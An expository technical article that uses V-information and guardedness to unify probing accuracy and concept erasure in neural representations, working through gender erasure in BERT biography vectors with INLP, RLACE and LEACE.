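# Usable information and guardedness: one formal frame for probing accuracy and concept erasure

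## Probes, concept erasure and why both must name their predictors

A neural network that processes text turns each input into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, before it produces an output. Such a vector is a representation of the input, written X. The individual numbers have no labels, so researchers have to test what a representation contains. They usually start with a concept Z, a labelled property of the input such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a biography describes a man or a woman. They then keep the network fixed and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict Z from X. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training data, the concept is in some sense present in the representation.

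Concept erasure instead looks for a function h, the erasure map, such that probes can no longer predict Z from h(X). *LEACE* (2023), a paper on one erasure method, gives two reasons to do this. An engineer may want to keep a classifier from using gender or race, and a researcher may want to learn what a model does with a concept by removing it and observing how the output changes. To check an erasure map, the experimenter trains a new probe, called an attacker, on the erased vectors. Probing and erasure therefore rely on the same measurement, and its result depends on which predictors the experimenter allows.

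### The running case: gender in biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which range from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They inferred each person's gender from gendered words in the text, and they acknowledge that this binary label leaves out people who do not fit it. The task is to predict the occupation, the task label Y, from the biography without its first sentence.

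The occupation classifiers correctly identified different shares of the men and women in an occupation, and the gap correlated with the occupation's existing gender imbalance. Deleting first names and pronouns from the text narrowed the gaps but didn't close them, because other words also correlate with gender. This is one reason to remove gender information from the representation instead of the text.

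Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, ran the biographies through BERT, a language model from Google, and represented each one by a single vector, the last-layer output at the marker BERT adds to the start of every text. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, used the same kind of vector, and their probe recovered gender from it with 99.32% accuracy, even though nobody had trained this copy of BERT to tell men from women.

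### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of test inputs predicted correctly. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. For gender in the biographies, the baseline is 53.52%, so a probe with 53% accuracy does no better than always predicting the most common gender.

Accuracy also ignores confidence. Most probes output a probability for each label, and log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label costs 0.15 bits, 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.)

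Entropy is the lowest log loss open to a predictor that knows the proportions of the labels and nothing else:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

With 53.52% of one gender and 46.48% of the other it comes to 0.996 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Z|X), is the log loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of each label given X. The difference between the two is mutual information:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid X).$$

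Suppose the two labels are equally common and X is a single yes-or-no feature that matches the label nine times in ten. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, H(Z|X) is 0.469 bits and the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

Nobody has the ideal predictor, of course. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, spell out what an actual probe q gives in its place. Its log loss exceeds the conditional entropy by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those of the probe. This divergence is never negative, and therefore

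$$I(X;Z) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z\mid X),$$

where $H_q(Z\mid X)$ is the log loss of the probe. The biographies allow a rough calculation. Take a predictor that repeats the answers of the 99.32% probe and always attaches the probability 0.9932 to them. Its log loss is about 0.059 bits, so, sampling error aside, the BERT vector carries at least 0.94 of the 0.996 bits that there are to know about the gender label. The bound works in one direction only. A probe with a log loss of 0.996 bits yields a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with any amount of information in X.

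One more fact about mutual information matters here. The data-processing inequality states that processing cannot create information:

$$I(f(X);Z) \le I(X;Z)$$

for every function f, and for noisy processing too. If noise flips the yes-or-no feature above once in ten times, the feature agrees with the label only 82% of the time and its information falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits.

A BERT vector is a function of the text, so it can carry no more information about gender than the original biography. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two texts share a vector, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. The text is then recoverable in principle from the vector, so both carry exactly the same information. This argument doesn't depend on BERT's training. It would apply equally to a network with random weights, provided that it too gave different texts different vectors. Mutual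 information therefore doesn't measure how easy a property is to extract, which is what makes a trained representation interesting. *LEACE* mentions the extreme possibility that a vector contains the concept in encrypted form, in which case no feasible predictor could read it but mutual information would still count it in full.

### How researchers erased concepts before 2023

In terms of mutual information, erasure requires I(h(X);Z) = 0. *MUtE* (2026), a paper on erasure, points out that this condition alone is too easy to meet, since a map that sends every input to the same constant vector satisfies it. An erasure map must also preserve the representation's other useful information. On the biographies, researchers measure this by how well a classifier still predicts occupation.

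The older approach, adversarial training, changes the network itself. Three parts train together: an encoder that produces the representation, a classifier that predicts Y from it, and an adversary that predicts Z from it. Updates to the adversary lower its loss on Z, while updates to the encoder lower the classifier's loss on Y and raise the adversary's loss. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer connects the encoder to the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass, which pushes the encoder to raise the adversary's loss.

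Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method on tweets, with sentiment as the task and the author's race, inferred from dialect, as the concept. The data were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%, and after 50 rounds of training the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the new attacker reached 63.1%. Ravfogel and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that, on the biographies, the adversaries fell close to chance during training, but new probes still recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

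Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, the method of *Null It Out*, leaves the network alone and edits finished vectors. Train a linear classifier for Z, which for a binary concept comes down to one direction w in the vector space. Remove from every vector its component along w:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

That classifier is now useless, but another linear classifier may still predict the concept. The procedure therefore trains a new one on the projected vectors, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear classifier beats the majority baseline.

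RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), from the 2022 paper, looks for the right projection directly. It sets up a minimax game between the weights θ of a linear predictor and a projection P that deletes k dimensions:

$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\, g(\theta^\top P x_n)\big).$$

Here ℓ is the loss and g converts the linear score into a prediction. Gradient steps on θ lower the loss and gradient steps on P raise it. Exact projections form an awkward, non-convex set, so the algorithm searches the convex hull of that set, which is the relaxation in the name. For the BERT biographies Ravfogel and colleagues report these accuracies:

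| Representation | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited BERT vectors | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, 1 direction removed | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP, 100 directions removed | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| RLACE, 1 direction removed | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| Majority baseline | 53.52% | 30.0% |

Removing one well-chosen direction achieves what INLP needed about a hundred directions to do, and it reduces occupation-prediction accuracy much less. The direction most useful to a classifier is generally not the best one to delete, as the paper proves for linear regression. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives RLACE's minimax objective as a special case of a more general editing scheme.

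### A probe at chance

After RLACE, the gender probe does slightly worse than the majority baseline, but the vectors may still encode gender. Experiments on GloVe, an older system that assigns one fixed vector to each word, give reason for this caution. The words in these experiments are labeled "male-biased" or "female-biased", and a linear classifier initially separates them perfectly. After INLP it scores 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the same edited vectors, scores 85.0%.

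Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, ran a similar comparison with a support vector machine, in a linear version and in a non-linear version with what is known as an RBF kernel:

| Edited GloVe vectors | Linear attacker | Non-linear attacker (RBF kernel) |
|---|---|---|
| After INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| After RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |

By contrast, *Null It Out* reports that an RBF-kernel machine stayed at chance after INLP on essentially the same test. A different number of deleted directions or different kernel settings could explain the conflict. Either way, "a non-linear classifier" is too imprecise a description of an attacker.

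A small constructed case makes it plain how a concept can be fully present and out of reach. Let X have two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z depend on whether their signs agree. Z is a function of X, so the mutual information is a full bit. But no linear probe can get its log loss below 1 bit, which is what a probe would score by ignoring X altogether. Allow the probe to multiply the coordinates and its loss can fall as close to zero as one likes. (A linear threshold rule can still be right on three of the four points, so the choice of score matters as well as the choice of predictor.)

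Iskander and colleagues erased against stronger predictors, using small neural networks where INLP uses linear classifiers. The RBF attacker's accuracy fell to 69.9%, a large improvement but still well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee against non-linear predictors, but under ideal conditions: the edited vector must be statistically independent of the concept across the whole population, and the original must be perfectly reconstructible.

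### A probe above chance

High probe scores are also hard to interpret. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. They probed ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, for part-of-speech tags, which have 45 possible labels. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. These labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can score well on them only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

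A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The larger probe can evidently learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and control scores selectivity. It is 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents this comparison as the answer to the worry about probe capacity.

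Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry, because they think "encodes the structure" and "has learned the task" are a false dichotomy. They argue that if probing estimates mutual information, a more powerful probe gives a tighter lower bound, so one should always use the best probe available. This follows from their premise, but the premise makes the question rather dull for a case like the biographies. The unedited texts contain "she" and "his", so it is clear before anyone trains a probe that the information is there, and by the data-processing argument BERT can add nothing to it. Researchers usually want to know whether BERT has put gender into a form that later computation can readily use. Limits on the probe are part of that question, so Hewitt and Liang are right to care about them.

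How much information a predictor can use depends on the predictor, and a final linear layer can exploit less than a deep network can. *Null It Out* therefore calls a set of vectors guarded "with respect to" a class of classifiers if no member of the class beats majority guessing, and it notes that the protection does not extend to non-linear classifiers. A small neural network may be able to recover gender from vectors even when no linear classifier can, so a claim that gender is "recoverable" or "gone" is incomplete until it names a predictor family V. Predictive V-information, or usable information, builds that family into the definition of information. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) use it to define guardedness as the condition that usable information about the concept is zero or below a stated limit.

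## Usable information: decodability relative to a predictor family

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information I(X;Z), which is why they recommend the best available probe. The same premise leads to a less welcome conclusion. Let S be a sentence and BERT(S) the vectors that BERT computes from it. If different sentences always get different vectors, some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence, and the data-processing inequality applies in both directions:

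$$I(S;Z) \ge I(\mathrm{BERT}(S);Z) \ge I(\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S));Z) = I(S;Z).$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so every quantity between them has the same value. Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers would therefore learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of the assumption about different vectors for decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and training takes finitely many gradient steps, with probability one no two prompts share a last-token vector. The proof doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions, and rounding the numbers inside a model can give two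 prompts the same vector.

Even where the proof applies, the text may be hard to recover from a vector that determines it. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct prompts exactly from the vectors at every position, trying candidate tokens one position at a time. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since the correct answer is unique.

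The same gap appears in Pimentel and colleagues' comparison of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. They assume that a BERT vector determines the word, and that the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT can't carry less information about parts of speech than fastText. For each estimate they trained 50 deep networks and kept the one that did best on validation data. In Turkish the chosen probe had a log loss of 0.36 bits with BERT but 0.23 bits with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. They attribute this to the finite training data, which must be right, because the true values can't be in that order.

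The argument is valid, but it doesn't explain why anyone would use BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction". They know of no attempt at one, except possibly *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which they mention in a footnote.

### The definitions

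Xu and colleagues keep the form of mutual information, a difference between two log losses, but they let only a stated set of predictors compete for the lowest loss. A predictor f outputs a probability for each possible value of Z. Write f[x] for its output when it sees the representation x, and f[∅] for its output when it sees nothing. A predictor family V is a set of such predictors, for example all linear classifiers or all neural networks with a given architecture. The V-entropy and the conditional V-entropy are

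$$H_V(Z) = \inf_{f\in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Z)\big], \qquad H_V(Z\mid X) = \inf_{f\in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Z)\big].$$

The symbol inf, for infimum, denotes the lowest value that the family reaches or can get arbitrarily close to. The second possibility is common in practice: a linear classifier that separates the labels perfectly can always lower its loss a little further by scaling up its weights. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

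$$I_V(X\to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z\mid X).$$

The expectations run over the whole population, so a probe trained on a sample only estimates these quantities.

Xu and colleagues require the predictor family V to satisfy optional ignorance, which means that a predictor must be able to ignore the representation. Formally, if some member of V outputs a distribution P for some input, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every x and for ∅.

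Without this condition the measure can give absurd results. Suppose X and Z are independent fair coins and V contains a single predictor of Z. With no input, it gives heads and tails equal probability, for a log loss of 1 bit. Given X, it assigns 90% probability to Z matching X. Its loss is then 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, or 1.74 bits on average, so X would contain −0.74 bits of information about Z. If the predictor instead assigns 90% probability to heads with no input and equal probability to heads and tails given X, then X appears to provide 0.74 bits of information about Z, even though the coins are independent.

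Most probes satisfy the condition because, when the weights on x are zero, the bias term (the constant a classifier adds to its score) can produce whatever fixed probabilities are needed. A linear classifier without a bias term does not satisfy it, because with zero weights it can only output equal probabilities.

### Two properties and two special cases

Optional ignorance implies that usable information is never negative. If a predictor f in V outputs P for ∅, then V also contains an f′ that outputs P for every x. The log loss of f′ with the representation equals that of f without it. The best predictor given X therefore does at least as well as the best one without it, so $H_V(Z\mid X) \le H_V(Z)$.

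Now suppose that X and Z are independent. Z has the same distribution whatever x is, so the log loss of any f is an average over x of the losses of the fixed distributions f[x]:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log f[x](z)\big] \ge H_V(Z).$$

The inequality holds because the family can output each f[x] without any input, and no such output has a loss below $H_V(Z)$. Usable information is therefore at most zero, and since it can't be negative, it is zero. The converse fails because X can determine Z completely without lowering the family's loss.

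If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. V then includes the predictor that outputs the true probabilities, whose log loss is H(Z|X) with the representation and H(Z) without it. The difference between these losses is the mutual information.

A much smaller family recovers a familiar statistic. Let Z be a number, or a vector of numbers, and not a label. Given x, each predictor outputs a normal distribution whose mean φ(x) is a linear function of x plus a constant. Given nothing, it outputs a normal distribution with some fixed mean μ. The variance is ½ in every coordinate, which makes the log loss in nats equal to the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the difference:

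$$I_V(X\to Z) = \min_\mu \mathbb{E}\lVert Z-\mu\rVert^2 - \min_\varphi \mathbb{E}\lVert Z-\varphi(X)\rVert^2 = R^2\cdot \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z).$$

Here R² is the share of variance that the regression explains and tr Cov(Z) is the total variance of Z, so Xu and colleagues describe the result as an unnormalised R². The R² of a linear regression is therefore, up to this scaling factor, the usable information for one particular predictor family.

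### One bit that linear predictors can't use

In the earlier example of four equally likely points (±1, ±1), Z = 1 when the two coordinates share a sign, and the mutual information between the point and Z is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that Z = 1. Its log loss at a point is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) if Z = 1 and log₂(1 + eˢ) if Z = 0. At the two points with Z = 1 the scores are b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂, which average b. At the two points with Z = 0 they are b + w₁ − w₂ and b − w₁ + w₂, which also average b. Both loss functions are convex, so the average loss over a pair of points is at least the loss at the average score. This gives

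$$\text{log loss} \ge \tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{-b}) + \tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{b}) \ge 1.$$

The last step uses convexity again, and both steps are equalities when all the weights and the bias are zero. The best linear probe therefore makes the same prediction for every X, so the usable information is 0 bits.

A probe that includes the product of the coordinates can use the score s = a·x₁x₂. The product is 1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0, so the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ) at every point. The loss is 0.452 bits at a = 1 and 0.010 bits at a = 5, and it tends to zero as a grows.

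| Predictor family | Conditional V-entropy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linear plus product, product weight at most 1 | 0.452 bits | 0.548 bits |
| Linear plus product, no limit on weights | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| All predictors | 0 bits | 1 bit (the mutual information) |

The second row shows that an architecture alone doesn't define a predictor family. Capping the size of the weights, as many training procedures do in some form, changes the family and therefore the usable information.

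### What computation can add

Replacing (x₁, x₂) with (x₁x₂, x₂) loses no information, because multiplying the new coordinates together gives back x₁. The mutual information with Z stays at 1 bit. But a linear probe can now decode Z from the first coordinate, so the information usable by linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for V-information.

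Xu and colleagues illustrate this with messages encrypted by RSA, a standard public-key method. Mutual information doesn't distinguish the encrypted text from the plain text, because unlimited computation can turn either into the other. A family of ordinary language-processing models can extract almost no information from the encrypted text but a good deal from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that family. BERT's processing of a sentence can likewise create usable information for a linear probe, a possibility that the argument from mutual information left out.

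A map t can't increase the usable information if, for every f in V, the predictor that applies t and then f is also in V, because any prediction from t(X) can then be made from X. This is why the unrestricted family obeys the data-processing inequality. For linear classifiers with a bias term, only non-linear processing can increase the usable information, since shifting, rotating, scaling or projecting the representation has the same effect as changing the classifier's weights and bias.

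Xu and colleagues also compared mutual information with usable information on synthetic 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits. In one version the motion is deterministic and every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't show which frames are neighbours. When they instead measured how much one frame helps an image model called PixelCNN++ predict another, their algorithm recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

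### Why the arrow has a direction

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning X provides as much information about Z as Z does about X. Usable information needn't be, because predicting in one direction can be much harder than in the other. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but no one knows a fast way to recover them from the product. Modern cryptography assumes that such one-way functions exist. If V contains everything computable in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length) and k is a one-way function, then $I_V(X\to k(X))$ is far larger than $I_V(k(X)\to X)$.

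Xu and colleagues consider this asymmetry an advantage when the relationship being studied is itself directional. They used cubic polynomial predictors to infer which genes regulate which from 660 simulated measurements of the activity of 20 genes, and did better than four standard estimators of mutual information. For probing, only the direction from X to Z matters, because how well gender predicts a BERT vector is no evidence of what a classifier could learn about gender from the vector.

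### Larger families

Let U be a family that contains all of V and possibly more. The infimum over a larger set can't be higher, so

$$H_U(Z) \le H_V(Z) \quad\text{and}\quad H_U(Z\mid X) \le H_V(Z\mid X).$$

The larger family can have less usable information than the smaller one, and Xu and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Usable information is the first entropy minus the second, so it shrinks if the first falls further than the second.

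Usable information can exceed the label's entropy, and it can fall when the predictor family grows. Suppose Z is 1 with probability 0.9, X is an exact copy of Z, and predictors in V can only assign Z = 1 a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1. This family satisfies optional ignorance. Without X, the best prediction is 1/2, because predicting 0 or 1 has infinite expected log loss, so $H_V(Z)$ is 1 bit. With X, the loss is zero. The usable information is therefore 1 bit, although the entropy of Z is only 0.469 bits. If V includes all predictors, the usable information falls to 0.469 bits.

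The same is true of normal distributions with fixed variance. When that variance is ½, Z has variance 4, and R² is 0.75, usable information is 3 nats, but if X and Z are jointly normal, their mutual information is only 0.69 nats. A variance of ½ is much too small for Z, so the loss without X is very high, and much of the usable information is a reduction in the loss caused by the wrong variance.

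The inference is safe when both families have the same entropy without the representation. It is enough that V can output the true proportions of the labels, because U then can too, and both no-input entropies equal H(Z). In that case

$$I_V(X\to Z) = I(X;Z) - \inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,f[x]\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Mutual information is now an upper bound, and enlarging the family can only close the gap. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, make the assumption explicit when they say that a larger family finds a task at least as easy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, assert the upper bound without it. This does little harm in practice, since a probe with a bias term and the usual softmax output, which turns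 scores into probabilities, can match the label proportions.

### Choosing the family

The choice of predictor family is still open. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that reads the representation. The probe would be linear if that part is a final linear layer, and structured like an attention head if it is an attention head. Attention heads let a network such as BERT combine information from different words.

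The paper applies this to syntax trees, which record how the words in a sentence depend on each other. It uses a deep network to estimate the information about the tree at 31.2 bits for an average English sentence. A newly trained probe in the form of an attention head extracted 28.0 of those bits from BERT's seventh layer. Forcing two of the probe's weight matrices to be equal, which makes the predictor family smaller, reduced the best result to 23 bits. An untrained network with BERT's architecture gave no comparable result, although by the 2020 argument it has the same mutual information with the tree.

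This is good evidence that training changes what an attention head could extract, but it doesn't show that BERT extracts it. No single head came close to reproducing the syntax in trees read from the attention weights that BERT itself computes.

The amount of training data also limits a probe, but a family V doesn't express this limit. The infimum in the definition refers to the best predictor in the family, regardless of how much data it would take to find it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) account for the amount of data explicitly. They take a predictor that starts from a prior belief and updates it on N examples, measure its log loss with and without the representation, and call the difference Bayesian mutual information.

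This difference can be negative. Suppose a predictor must guess one fair coin from another, independent one. It has seen no data and initially assigns probability two thirds to the coins matching. Its expected loss is 1.085 bits, against 1 bit for a predictor that ignores the other coin, so the information is −0.085 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect with real representations when examples were very scarce, as predictions were worse with BERT's long vectors than with no vector. Under certain regularity conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information as N grows. V-information thus describes what a family can extract when data are plentiful, and a probe trained on a few hundred examples may extract much less.

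### Usable information in a single input

Usable information is an average over inputs, and it can hide large differences between them. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta therefore define pointwise V-information for a single input x with label z:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to z) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](z) + \log_2 g'[x](z).$$

Here g is the best predictor in V without the input and g′ is the best with it. If g gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and g′ raises this to 0.9, the input is worth 0.85 bits. If g′ lowers it to 0.1, the input is worth −2.32 bits. Individual values can be negative, but their population average, $I_V(X\to Z)$, cannot. Examples with strongly negative values are often worth checking. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the examples with the lowest values in two common language datasets were mislabeled.

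One can also average over a subset, such as the biographies of nurses, but the result is generally not the usable information for that subset, because g and g′ are the best predictors for the whole population. A predictor fitted only to the nurses' biographies might do better on them.

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses averages of this kind to test datasets for shortcuts. One test uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs gave the language model T5 0.969 bits of usable information. When Zhang and colleagues hid every word that did not occur in both sentences, 0.289 bits remained, so the overlapping words alone provided almost 30% of the usable information.

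Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had a language model select listings and measured how much a listing's text helped a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, predict the decision. After the release of ChatGPT, the average rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest rise possible. The data are observational, so they don't establish whether sellers were deliberately writing for machines. But when Frey and Ethayarajh tested people on the same listings, they found little or no change in the information that humans could use.

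## Guardedness: removal stated as a limit on usable information

An erasure map succeeds against a predictor family if it leaves that family little usable information. Ravfogel and colleagues make this a definition in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. The map h ε-guards the representation X with respect to the concept Z over the family V if

$$I_V(h(X)\to Z) < \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance ε is measured in bits or nats. Usable information is never negative, so no map can meet the condition with ε = 0. Complete removal means that a map meets it for every positive ε. This lets us replace a vague claim, such as "gender is gone from these vectors", with a precise one, such as "this map 0.01-guards the vectors with respect to gender over linear classifiers". Ravfogel and colleagues mostly study log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities as a linear probe does.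 They call guardedness over this family log-linear guardedness.

The definition does not require the erased vectors to keep any information, so a constant map satisfies it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* adds such a requirement in a much stronger notion, perfect nonlinear guardedness. The erased vector must be independent of the concept, and no other concept-independent function of the original vector may carry more information about that original vector.

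The definition also refers to a whole population, which nobody observes. Ravfogel and colleagues give an empirical version that replaces the population with a dataset. A function h empirically ε-guards the dataset if the usable information, computed with averages over the N examples instead of expectations, is below ε. Xu and colleagues had defined empirical V-information the same way.

The empirical and population versions can differ a great deal. Take 500 vectors with 1,000 coordinates each and give them random labels. Unless the vectors happen to line up in some special way, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly, so the empirical usable information equals the full entropy of the labels, while the population value is zero. The empirical value can also be too low. An eraser can bring linear usable information to exactly zero on the dataset it was fitted to, but He, Li and colleagues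 (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this doesn't automatically carry over to unseen data. Ravfogel and colleagues leave precise bounds on the difference to future work and measure guardedness on held-out biographies.

### The worst representation for every loss

*LEACE* takes the term from Ravfogel and colleagues but defines it without mentioning information. Let 𝔏 be a set of loss functions. The representation X guards Z if, for every loss L in 𝔏,

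$$X \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{X'} \; \inf_{f\in V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X'),Z)\big].$$

X guards Z if replacing it with another random vector X′ could not raise the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can achieve when predicting Z. Here X′ can be any random vector that has the same dimension as X, has a finite mean, and is jointly distributed with Z. X is then among the worst possible representations for predicting Z with V.

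A short argument connects this definition to a limit on usable information. Assume, as *LEACE* does, that V contains every constant predictor. One candidate for X′ is the zero vector, on which every predictor is constant. Its lowest loss is therefore that of the best constant predictor, which *LEACE* calls the trivially attainable loss. If X is among the worst representations, its lowest loss is at least this high, and it can't be higher because the constant predictors are available for X too. So the best predictor given X does exactly as well as the best constant predictor.

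The converse also holds because constant predictors are always available. The lowest loss achievable from any representation therefore cannot exceed the trivially attainable loss, so any X whose lowest loss equals it is among the worst representations for prediction.

If cross-entropy is the only loss in 𝔏, the lowest loss given X is the conditional V-entropy $H_V(Z\mid X)$, and the trivially attainable loss is $H_V(Z)$. The two are equal exactly when usable information is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues would then call the representation ε-guarded for every positive ε.

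Beyond this point of agreement, each definition covers something the other leaves out. The *LEACE* definition has no tolerance, so a representation with a millionth of a bit of usable information fails it just as one with a full bit does. But it can cover many losses at once, which matters because a family may gain nothing under one loss and a lot under another. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and V contains the constant predictors and one other, which is right nine times in ten but always gives its answer a probability of 0.9999. Its rare mistakes raise its log loss to 1.33 bits, worse than the 1 bit of the best constant, so usable information is zero. Yet its average squared error is 0.10, against 0.25 for the best constant.

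*LEACE* defines linear guardedness as guardedness against all predictors of the form b + Wx under every non-negative convex loss. For these predictors, zero usable information under log loss guarantees guardedness under the other losses too, because both conditions hold exactly when all classes have the same average vector. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, uses the same definition with squared loss alone and derives an equivalent condition, zero covariance between the representation and the label.

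At the other extreme, V can be rich enough that guardedness means full statistical independence. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses functions from a characteristic kernel space. Such a space is large enough that if the erased vector and the concept are dependent, some function of the vector correlates with some function of the concept. If no such pair correlates, the vector and the concept are independent, and their mutual information is zero.

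### Probing and erasure on one scale

With these definitions, probing and erasure are two uses of one measurement:

| | Probing | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's input | X | h(X) |
| Family and loss | V, log loss | V, log loss |
| Baseline | $H_V(Z)$ | $H_V(Z)$ |
| Claim | $I_V(X\to Z)$ is this large | $I_V(h(X)\to Z)$ is below ε |

The difference between the two values is the usable information that h removed:

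$$I_V(X\to Z) - I_V(h(X)\to Z) = H_V(Z\mid h(X)) - H_V(Z\mid X).$$

The baseline cancels, so the amount removed is simply the rise in the best achievable log loss.

The biographies give a rough example. Let V be the set of linear decision rules that each assign the same probability to all their answers, though this probability can differ between rules. By the earlier estimate, V can use about 0.94 bits of information about gender before erasure. After RLACE, a new probe did no better than the majority guess, so the map seems to have removed all of this usable information.

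"Removed" also needs the qualification "for V". Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates u and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and u alone determines the label. A linear probe can predict the label from u, which gives it 1 bit of usable information. The map h(u, v) = (uv, v) turns this into the earlier example, in which the label depends on whether two coordinates share a sign and linear probes can use 0 bits. By the definition, h has completely erased the concept for linear predictors. But h loses no information, since multiplying the new coordinates gives back u, and the mutual information with the label remains 1 bit.

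Applying h again restores the original vectors, and this second step "removes" −1 bit. For linear classifiers, only a non-linear map can make the amount removed negative.

The subtraction only makes sense if everything apart from h stays fixed. In published comparisons it often doesn't.

On the GloVe words, a small neural network could still recover gender after INLP had left linear classifiers unable to. Subtracting the network's score after erasure from a linear classifier's score before erasure would not measure the effect of erasure on either family of classifiers. A penalty on large weights, which in effect caps them, causes a less obvious problem. Suppose X is +1 or −1 and matches an evenly split label perfectly, and the probe's weight can't exceed 1. Usable information is then 0.548 bits. Dividing X by 100 reduces it to 0.007 bits, although only the scale of the representation has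 changed.

The linear leakage probes in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* have such a penalty, and the experimenters follow the common practice of choosing its strength for each probe on validation data. This lets a probe compensate for a change of scale, but it also means that the probe family may differ before and after erasure.

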